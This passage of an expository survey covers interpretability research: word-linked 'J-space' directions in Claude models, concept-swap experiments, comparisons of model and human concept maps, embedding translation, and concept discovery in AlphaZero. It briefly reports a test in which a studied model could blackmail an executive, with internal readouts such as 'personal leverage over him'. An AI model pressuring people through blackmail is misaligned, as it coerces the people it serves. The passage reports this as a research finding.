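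The vocabulary also favours English. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that token vocabularies contain a disproportionate number of whole English words. Their response appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses from outside researchers that Anthropic published. Both lenses return single tokens, so if the vocabulary has "butterfly" as one token and splits the Finnish word into four, the lens can return the English word but not the Finnish one, however the model represents butterflies.

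Results from another company's model also make English look less special. Neel Nanda, first author on the study of addition modulo 113, now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reports in his commentary that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He also gives preliminary evidence that, when the model reads an ambiguous sentence, Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" become active and seem to affect how it processes the sentence. This would fit the semantic hub account, in which the label comes from whatever languages dominate the training data.

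The multilingual evidence favours a shared code that is closer to some languages than to others. How much closer may well vary between models, and Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, is an old and rather extreme case.

### A few words in a large vector

At each layer, the Jacobian lens links every token to a direction. There are more tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions), so some combination of these directions can usually reproduce any activation. If researchers allowed all combinations, it would be trivially true that a model's states consist of words.

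Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few words at a time. They write an activation as

$$h \approx c_1v_1 + c_2v_2 + \dots + c_kv_k,\qquad c_i \ge 0,\quad k \le 25$$

where each *v* is the direction for one token. The J-space is the set of vectors that such short sums can produce, and whatever part of an activation the sum misses lies outside it. They chose 25 because about that many directions are typically active above chance level. This doesn't mean 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once, and at any single layer only one or two.

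The lens gives different kinds of result at different depths, which the researchers measure from 0 at the input to 100 at the output.

| Depth | What the lens shows | What the researchers make of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | Mostly noise | Either the states aren't verbal yet or the lens can't read them |
| About 38 to 92 | Abstract words that persist from one position to the next | Intermediate results that many parts of the model can use |
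| Above about 92 | The next token | Preparation of the output |

The researchers call the middle range a workspace, after a theory that information becomes conscious in people when the brain broadcasts it widely. Whether we can learn anything about consciousness from the comparison is a separate question.

One experiment suggests that activations become more discrete at about depth 38, whichever lens one uses. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about depth 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, note that J-space activity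 is "spiky", which they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. Such activity is more word-like than a smooth mixture would be, though a discrete symbol needn't be a word.

Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. That share is a poor guide to the J-space's importance, and the researchers tested its importance by swapping.

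A swap exchanges an activation's components along two word directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" occurs in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that fitted the swapped-in word in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

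Swapping the middle step works about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly and there is no middle step. Nanda considers a related explanation for questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne: the model might represent a general Frenchness and a request for a capital, and add them to get Paris. He thinks this unlikely for Claude because swapping the middle step works earlier. In some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, however, the two swaps worked about equally well, so this simpler explanation may be right for some questions in that model.

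Swapping a word direction also doesn't show that the part of the activation outside the J-space has no effect. To test this, the researchers averaged activations to get concept vectors without using the lens, then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. They did this for one task in which the model thought of something, such as a sport, and then named it, and for another in which it answered two-step questions.

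| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | Two-step answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| The concept's part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The concept's part outside | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical concept vector in the naming task and roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the two-step task, but it accounted for most of the effect on the model's answers. The last row suggests that the part outside affects these answers mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

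Claude can also use one word direction to answer several kinds of question. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed its answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if Claude kept a separate representation of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. This reuse is good evidence that the direction represents a concept.

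Swapping works much less well outside geography. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none for number words. Gurnee and colleagues think Claude either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't line up with the number tokens. The second would be unsurprising, given the circles and helices that researchers have found in other models.

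Their trace of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 shows the same mixture within one problem. The lens displayed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. It also showed "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result into it.

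### What still works without the words

If a model did all its thinking in words, removing them should stop it from doing anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was likely to write next, so that a failure wouldn't just mean it couldn't produce the answer.

Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under the heaviest version of the removal. Its performance at translation, summarising, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing removed. But it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage, and it still wrote fluent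 text.

On mathematics problems, losing the J-space harmed the model's performance much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that the written text then holds the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold.

The fluent writing could still depend on word directions that survived the removal. In a more targeted experiment, the researchers gave Claude eight passages and swapped the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another language. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" for one passage, Claude said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted.

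Claude must therefore have had another representation of the passage being Spanish that the swap did not change. Spanish is a familiar category with a word for it, but the model doesn't need the state linked to that word to write Spanish. Anthropic compares this with people who speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

Counting characters separates the two kinds of state even more clearly, because the count appears in the J-space only when Claude is asked about it. A model that continues a text with a fixed line width has to know roughly how long the current line is. While Claude did this, number words were almost absent from the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, Claude answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer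 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from F to S. They found the same pattern across eleven passages.

An instruction can also change the words in a model's J-space without changing what the model represents about the text. When told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, Claude had "python" in its J-space. But a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely responded, though it responded strongly to real Python code. Conversely, a past-tense sentence strongly activated a probe for tense even though the word "past" ranked far down the lens's list.

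These results count against the idea that the model puts every thought into words before using it. They also don't suggest that the remaining activity is alien. People have words for the language of a passage, the length of a line and the tense of a verb, and the researchers could design these tests only because they had those words.

### A lens that returns only words

The Jacobian lens always produces a ranked list of the model's tokens, even if its input is random numbers. A list of human words therefore can't by itself show that the model has only human concepts.

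How sharply a readout favours a few tokens gives some information. The researchers measured this for features found by another method, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions. At the best layer, only about 15 per cent of features both had a sharp readout and did more than push the model to output the next word. The features with no clear readout included one for the variable in a loop that counts down, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers.

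No single word names any of these features, but the short descriptions in the previous sentence do. So a feature can be outside the J-space without being beyond human concepts. These examples are only weak evidence that features outside the J-space generally match human concepts, since any such list would leave out features that people can't describe.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make sense of some readouts in the middle layers. They haven't yet studied these readouts systematically, and they don't know whether they are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise. The third possibility matters most for the question of alien content. Investigating it would require collecting these readouts, finding the states that reliably produce them, and testing whether changing those states consistently changes the model's behaviour.

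Many ordinary concepts are missing as well. "Prompt injection", the name for hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, shows up as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which a reader has to put together. The lens also returns words in no order. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how they are related, and the researchers think the model may well have structure that the lens misses.

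In their commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long imagine a "W-space", the set of representations that the model uses for flexible thought. The vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", while the W-space has a single representation of dogs. It might also have one for sheepdogs, and different ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The J-space would then roughly approximate part of the W-space. Nanda likewise expects even models that read each digit as a separate token to have a direction for twenty-two.

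Butlin and his co-authors also think the way the lens selects directions could exaggerate how much they belong together. It selects directions that affect what the model will say, so we should expect them to be influential, but they might have little else in common. This is a reasonable objection to treating the J-space as a unified system. It is weaker against the spider experiment, where the word affects an answer that doesn't contain it.

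Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways to get beyond single tokens. For the first, the template lens, they had Claude write short passages that each led up to one of about 12,700 common words without using it. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the end of its passages and subtracted the average for the other words. After they corrected for how the numbers in the activations vary together, this gave a direction for the whole word, however many tokens it has.

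The template lens found "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens found only "phot". When the researchers replaced the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, Claude gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as "German" instead of "Russian". The method's drawbacks are that someone has to choose the words in advance and that it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

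The second method, the oracle lens, uses a trained model to propose short phrases whose directions together reproduce an activation as closely as possible. In a test where the model being studied could blackmail an executive, the Jacobian lens found "black", while the oracle lens found "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". After the same kind of correction, the oracle lens's phrases accounted on average for 31 per cent of the variance.

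Both extensions can recover familiar ideas that don't fit into one token, so a concept is less likely to look foreign only because its name is too long. But both start from words and phrases that already exist. The other 69 per cent might include grammar, formatting, familiar ideas that the phrases missed, and perhaps concepts with no name, but we can't tell from the figure how much there is of each.

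### In what sense a model thinks in words

The best-supported claim is fairly narrow. When a large Claude model has to infer something it hasn't read and use it in a further step, it often carries the result in directions linked to words, roughly between 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. The same is true when it has to report on something. In these tasks, changing the linked words changes the answer, so they help cause it. Nanda's replication makes it unlikely that this is peculiar to Claude, though he doubts that all the details will hold for other models.

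Nobody has shown that these words form sentences. "Thinking in words" usually suggests an inner voice that says one thing after another, but the lens shows several words at once without any grammar. The tracing of opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that models can combine concepts in a structured way, but that structure was in how features interacted and needn't resemble that of an English sentence.

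The evidence mostly suggests that models don't think in words when they continue a text, keep to a line width or judge grammar. There is no such evidence for the first third of the network. The researchers can't say in advance which tasks will need the J-space, and the terms "flexible" and "automatic" partly just restate what they found.

Words may have this role for several reasons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient to keep results in a form close to them. Most of its input consists of tokens too. Nanda adds that many parts of a network have to use the same direction for a concept such as basketball, and that almost any direction would do. During training, different prompts push that direction different ways, and most of these pushes cancel out. But if they share even a slight bias towards the direction for saying "basketball",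 that bias accumulates.

On Nanda's account, a word direction is something like a shared address where different parts of the network can find a concept. This account describes the concept's format but leaves open how closely the concept matches what people mean by the word. A useful concept without a name could also have an address, but it would probably be harder to find with a method that starts from the vocabulary.

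Gurnee and colleagues' explanation leads them to predict that language models that can generate images will develop a visual part of the workspace, which a list of tokens would describe badly. They reason that the form of a system's output may shape the form of its intermediate results. People, for example, also think in images and planned movements, perhaps because they do more than talk.

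## Comparing the concept maps of machines and people

The lenses described above start from a vocabulary, so they tend to miss concepts that have no words. Researchers can avoid this by showing a system many items, mapping which ones it treats as alike, and comparing that map with one from another system or from people. This doesn't require naming any internal state. If two systems use the same concepts, they should group the same things together, even if they store different numbers.

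### Two similarity tables

Suppose that system A stores two numbers for each of four objects and system B stores four.

| Object | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | (3, 1) | (2, 1, 2, 1) |
| Cucumber | (4, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| Fire engine | (1, 3) | (2, −1, 2, −1) |
| Yellow bus | (0, 4) | (2, −2, 2, −2) |

We can measure how alike two objects are for a system by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For the tomato and the cucumber, system A gives 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12, and system B gives 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 12. The two systems give the same results for all six pairs, although their lists have different lengths. System C, by contrast, gives more weight to colour.

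| Pair | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato, cucumber | 12 | 8 |
| Tomato, fire engine | 6 | 10 |
| Tomato, bus | 4 | 4 |
| Cucumber, fire engine | 4 | 2 |
| Cucumber, bus | 0 | 2 |
| Fire engine, bus | 12 | 12 |

One measure of agreement is the correlation between the two columns, which is 0.81 here (1 would be perfect). Neuroscientists developed this method, called representational similarity analysis. Another measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. The tomato's nearest neighbour is the cucumber for A and the fire engine for C, but the other three objects have the same nearest neighbour for both, so the overlap is 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.33, since each object has three possible neighbours.

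Such a table is meant to leave out the format, but it also leaves out most of the content. If we swap the tomato with the fire engine and the cucumber with the bus, system A's table stays the same. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues more generally that similar internal structures are not enough to show that models represent the same things, and that researchers should also look at the tasks the models use those structures for.

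### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows of the same objects, and a good enough learner might work out what the objects are like from either set.

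Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world and learners that pick up which things occur together. Such a learner ends up with a table in which the similarity of *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose dogs appear on 10 per cent of occasions and so do leads. By chance, both would appear together on 1 per cent of occasions. If they actually appear together on 4 per cent, that is 4 times the chance rate, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, pictures and sentences would have the same frequencies, and a vision model and a language model would learn the same table. The real world doesn't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

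Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on real models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar maps. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours between the two kinds of model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

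### What later work has confirmed and disputed

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some scores rise with the number of entries in a model's vectors, even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which gives them more chances of a high score.

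Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and to recompute the score many times. The score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, τ, becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

If τ is 0.20, a raw score of 0.28 becomes 0.10, and any score below τ counts as zero. Gröger and colleagues applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a common measure that compares whole tables, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More able language models agreed more with vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

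Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the shared neighbours show much. In a collection of 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two language models, or two vision models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in large collections.

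As the collection grew, the agreement between text and images stayed stable if the neighbourhood always included the nearest 1 per cent. So the models share broad categories but arrange their members differently. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this difference, because making captions longer stopped improving the agreement at 100 to 250 words. Noise alone doesn't explain the rest, since six language models ordered the members of categories in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

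Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly attribute this to Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between agreement and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66 across 21 language models, and it was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on maths problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

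With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues measured this overlap with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, the coarse setting that Koepke and colleagues criticise, so the two results are compatible. Better language models probably share more of the broad layout with vision models, but neither study shows that they share the fine detail.

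*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) provides some evidence that language models share ways of using concepts as well as static maps of them. The researchers placed each word in prompts that drew attention to its category, its feel and appearance, or the emotions it evokes, and measured how its vector moved in 23 models from six families. The movements differed from word to word, but their pattern in one model predicted movements in another better than chance.

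Whether models agree more on overall distances or on close neighbours depends on what researchers compare. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong agreement between language models on overall distances and weaker agreement on close neighbours, roughly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the result depends on the test items as well as the models. A single alignment score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the measure and the items.

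### Translation without paired examples

A text-embedding model turns a passage into one vector, usually so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Vectors from different models are normally incompatible. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator, vec2vec, on a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so the training data had no examples of the same passage encoded by both models.

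The training requires that another network be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, that translating a vector there and back return the original, and that translation preserve similarities between passages. Without the similarity requirement, the share of correct matches for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to zero.

This method could not work for the four objects above, because nothing in system A's table distinguishes the tomato from the fire engine. A million passages presumably form a much less regular shape, so there are fewer ways to match one map to the other.

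Jha and colleagues tested the translator by translating one model's vector for a passage and comparing the result with 8,192 candidate vectors from the other model. They checked whether the closest candidate was the vector for the same passage. They also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. GTR, Granite, E5 and GTE are text-embedding models, and CLIP learned from both images and text.

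| Models | Test material | Cosine similarity | Correct match came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | Questions and Wikipedia text | 0.81 | 99% |
| E5 to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia text | 0.74 | 82% |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 0.74 | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |
| Granite to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia text | 0.78 | 35% |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia text | 0.62 | 0% |

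Across all pairs of text-only models, the correct match came first for 82 to 100 per cent of the ordinary passages. Some of these pairs were easy because GTE, E5 and Stella all build on an older network, BERT, and their vectors often matched without translation. The results for unrelated models are more impressive, since their untranslated vectors matched no better than chance.

The medical records show why cosine similarity alone is a poor test. Translations from GTR to E5 had a cosine similarity of 0.82 but matched the right record only 1 per cent of the time. They were probably in the right general region but didn't capture the differences between patients. Translation into CLIP was also weak, so the evidence for a shared map is much stronger for text models than for models that also learn from images.

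The translator needs a lot of data. With 50,000 vectors from one of the models, it found 81 per cent of matches, but with 10,000 it found only 1 per cent. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations instead, which suggests that the maps of different text models may differ by little more than rotation and stretching.

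Jha and colleagues also extracted information about company emails from the translated vectors alone. They succeeded for as many as 80 per cent of a sample of 50 emails, depending on the models, with GPT-4o judging the results. So the translation preserves some meaning as well as geometry. But all these models learned from human writing, so the experiment can't show whether their common map comes from the world or from the way people describe it.

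### Odd-one-out judgements

Researchers can't read people's concepts directly as vectors, so they infer people's concept maps from their choices. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing any pair. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk may go together as food when the third object is a table. If wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine instead, since both are drinks.

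The standard collection contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Researchers fit a short list of numbers to each object so that the lists predict people's choices. Each position in the list is a dimension, which people name after looking at the objects that score highest on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports 66 such dimensions from human judgements, including "animal-related", "valuable or precious", "red" and "long or thin".

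In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the task to language models, some of which also process images, and collected another 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. They too obtained 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do for people. They say the models' representations are "not identical" to human ones but share fundamental similarities with them. The models that could process images matched human choices better (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025).

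The equal number of dimensions is weak evidence that the dimensions match, because the number depends partly on how researchers fit the lists. The differences between the dimensions are more informative. Language models tend to capture what things look and feel like less well than people do. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that the models' representations predicted human choices less accurately than the ceiling of about 68 per cent set by people's agreement with one another, and that they differed from people's on visual dimensions.

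*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports close agreement on qualities such as emotion and weaker agreement on the senses and movement. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were, which the study links to GPT-4's additional training on images.

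An image classifier can differ from people in the opposite direction. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each set of three images, they paired the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's choice of odd one out.

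| | People | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 4.7 million | 20 million |
| Images | 1,854 | 24,102 |
| Dimensions | 68 | 70 |
| Main basis of the dimensions | What kind of thing it is | What it looks like, or a mixture of looks and kind |

Two experts classified the dimensions without relying on the network's own labels and found the network's dimensions harder to interpret overall than the human ones. Some of VGG-16's dimensions combined properties that people tend to separate, such as being green and being organic. Others looked human on their own but only approximately matched human dimensions in a direct comparison. Four other networks had a similar visual bias. People had supplied all 1,000 of VGG-16's categories, so learning human labels does not by itself produce a human concept map.

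Models and people also differ within familiar categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that language models form broad categories much like people's but miss finer structure, such as which members people consider most typical. A model could therefore group robins and penguins as birds, as we do, without treating the robin as the better example. The study compares how models and people balance storing less information against keeping meaning, using measures that, by its own account, capture only part of human abstraction. A person makes this trade-off when they remember a sentence about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground as "big scary dog near kids".

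### Why the maps agree

Lenient measures explain some of the agreement, particularly in the early claims about whole tables, but not all of it. The overlap of neighbours holds up under the shuffling test, and a translator passed a fairly demanding test by picking out the right passage from 8,192 candidates.

The models may also have absorbed human categories from human data. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that people built vocabularies over many generations, and that words don't simply follow divisions in nature. Very few people could invent number words, for example, but almost anyone can learn them and use them to keep track of exact quantities. A model that learns to predict language gets thousands of such ready-made distinctions.

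Image networks provide some support for this explanation. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) tested networks on sets of three objects for which people's choices should be very consistent. Networks trained on images and text made almost no errors, while networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs made many. But the networks trained with text had also seen much more data. A network trained on a very large collection of images without captions did equally well, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of scale.

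Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, looked at categories that a network had never learned to label. Two ImageNet classifiers produced similar activations for different pictures of cats, of dogs and of cars, but much less consistent ones for microscope images and for rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. This fits the view that the human labels created the categories. But the test used only 100 images of each kind, and rangoli designs may vary more than cats do.

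The remaining explanation is that the world has divisions that any good learner will find. DINOv2, the vision model in several of these comparisons, learned from images without labels or captions, yet its map still overlaps with those of language models. Huh and colleagues also found that arranging colours by how often they occur together, in images or in text, gives a layout close to the one people perceive. So some of the agreement can arise without human labels.

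Even so, people shape the images used in training without labels. They choose what to photograph, usually put it near the middle of the frame and use cameras designed for human eyes. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often set out to imitate human abilities, which could make their systems look alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. The most informative version would use recordings that no person had framed, such as sonar or video from a camera on a wild animal, and would keep the amount of data and the size of the networks equal. Researchers could then add captions to half of the training data and see which human dimensions appear only in the network trained with captions. Both explanations predict that the networks would separate animals from rocks, so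 that result would not help decide between them. The dimension "valuable or precious" is a better test, because it is hard to see how a network could learn it from sonar.

The learner's goal also matters, because it determines which differences are worth tracking. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that predict how a situation changes after an action. The ideal comparison would use a system that learned without human influence. AlphaZero is closer to this because it learned chess without human games, though people invented the game.

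Researchers could also look for the reverse pattern, a distinction that many independently trained systems make and people don't. Human categories would not explain it, and shuffling could rule out chance. Researchers rarely look for one in the comparisons above, because they score models by how well they match people or each other. A consistent departure from the human map lowers the score, as an error would.

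## Systems that found concepts people lacked

Chess is a good place to look for distinctions that a machine makes and people don't, because experts have been recording what they know about it for centuries. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess without using any human games. It started with random weights, played against itself and became stronger than any person. If it has concepts that no chess book contains, it can't have copied them from people.

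### What AlphaZero shares with chess players

AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search program uses the network to explore sequences of moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in this network. They wrote each concept as a small function, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They then trained probes to predict the function's value from the network's activations. They used 116 functions of their own as well as parts of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine.

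The probes recovered many of these concepts, at least in part. The researchers also measured how much each piece contributed to the network's estimate of the result. After about 128,000 training steps, these values were close to the ones beginners learn. The number and value of the pieces mattered first, and king safety and mobility became more important later. Human data can't explain this agreement, so the game itself must lead a good learner to some of the concepts people use.

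Separate training runs of the same system can learn different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two training runs of AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and two other runs gave the other reply nearly as much. So a departure from human practice may be an accident of one training run.

McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human labels, and couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in deeper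 layers. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. Accuracy might also fall simply because information such as who controls the centre may no longer be needed in layers close to the choice of move.

### Extracting a concept without naming it

In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where its 37th move surprised Lee and the commentators. One surprising move doesn't reveal the general idea behind it, if there is one, though people often cite move 37 as superhuman knowledge. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding such ideas. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network stores it as a direction in its activations.

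To find the direction, they use the program's own choices. When AlphaZero's search examines a position, it produces a chosen line of play and many worse ones. Suppose the chosen line is better because something increases along it, such as the freedom of the pieces. The direction for that quality should then score higher on the chosen line than on a rejected line after every move. The researchers look for the simplest list of numbers *v* that meets this condition:

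$$\text{minimise } \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations after move *t* of the chosen and rejected lines. The method minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*, which favours lists with many zeros. If the program chose the line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

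A list of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a gap of at least 1. In a made-up example with activations of three numbers, the chosen line gives (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 1, 3), and the rejected line gives (1, 2, 2) and then (1, 0, 3). The smallest list that works is (0.5, 0, 0), with gaps of 1 and 1.5. Whatever the first entry tracks is now a candidate concept, although nobody has said what it is. In AlphaZero the list can have 16,384 entries, and the researchers compare the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves.

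The researchers focused on knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training. They chose chess positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They also searched only two late layers of the network, where representations of positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than representations of positions from grandmasters' games.

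### Two filters

Many of the candidates were already known to chess players or applied to only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected positions in which the same list *v* separated the chosen line from a worse one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the full version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest.

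Students trained on examples of a concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took the main directions along which activations vary in AlphaZero's games (*u*ᵃ) and in human games (*u*ʰ), and checked which set could better reconstruct the concept:

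$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

For example, let the concept be (3, 4) and allow one direction from each set. If the human direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (3, 0), and the squared error is 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8), multiplying it by 5 reproduces the concept exactly, so the error is 0. The novelty score is then 16 − 0 = 16. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it with less error than the human directions for every number of directions they tried.

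The first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

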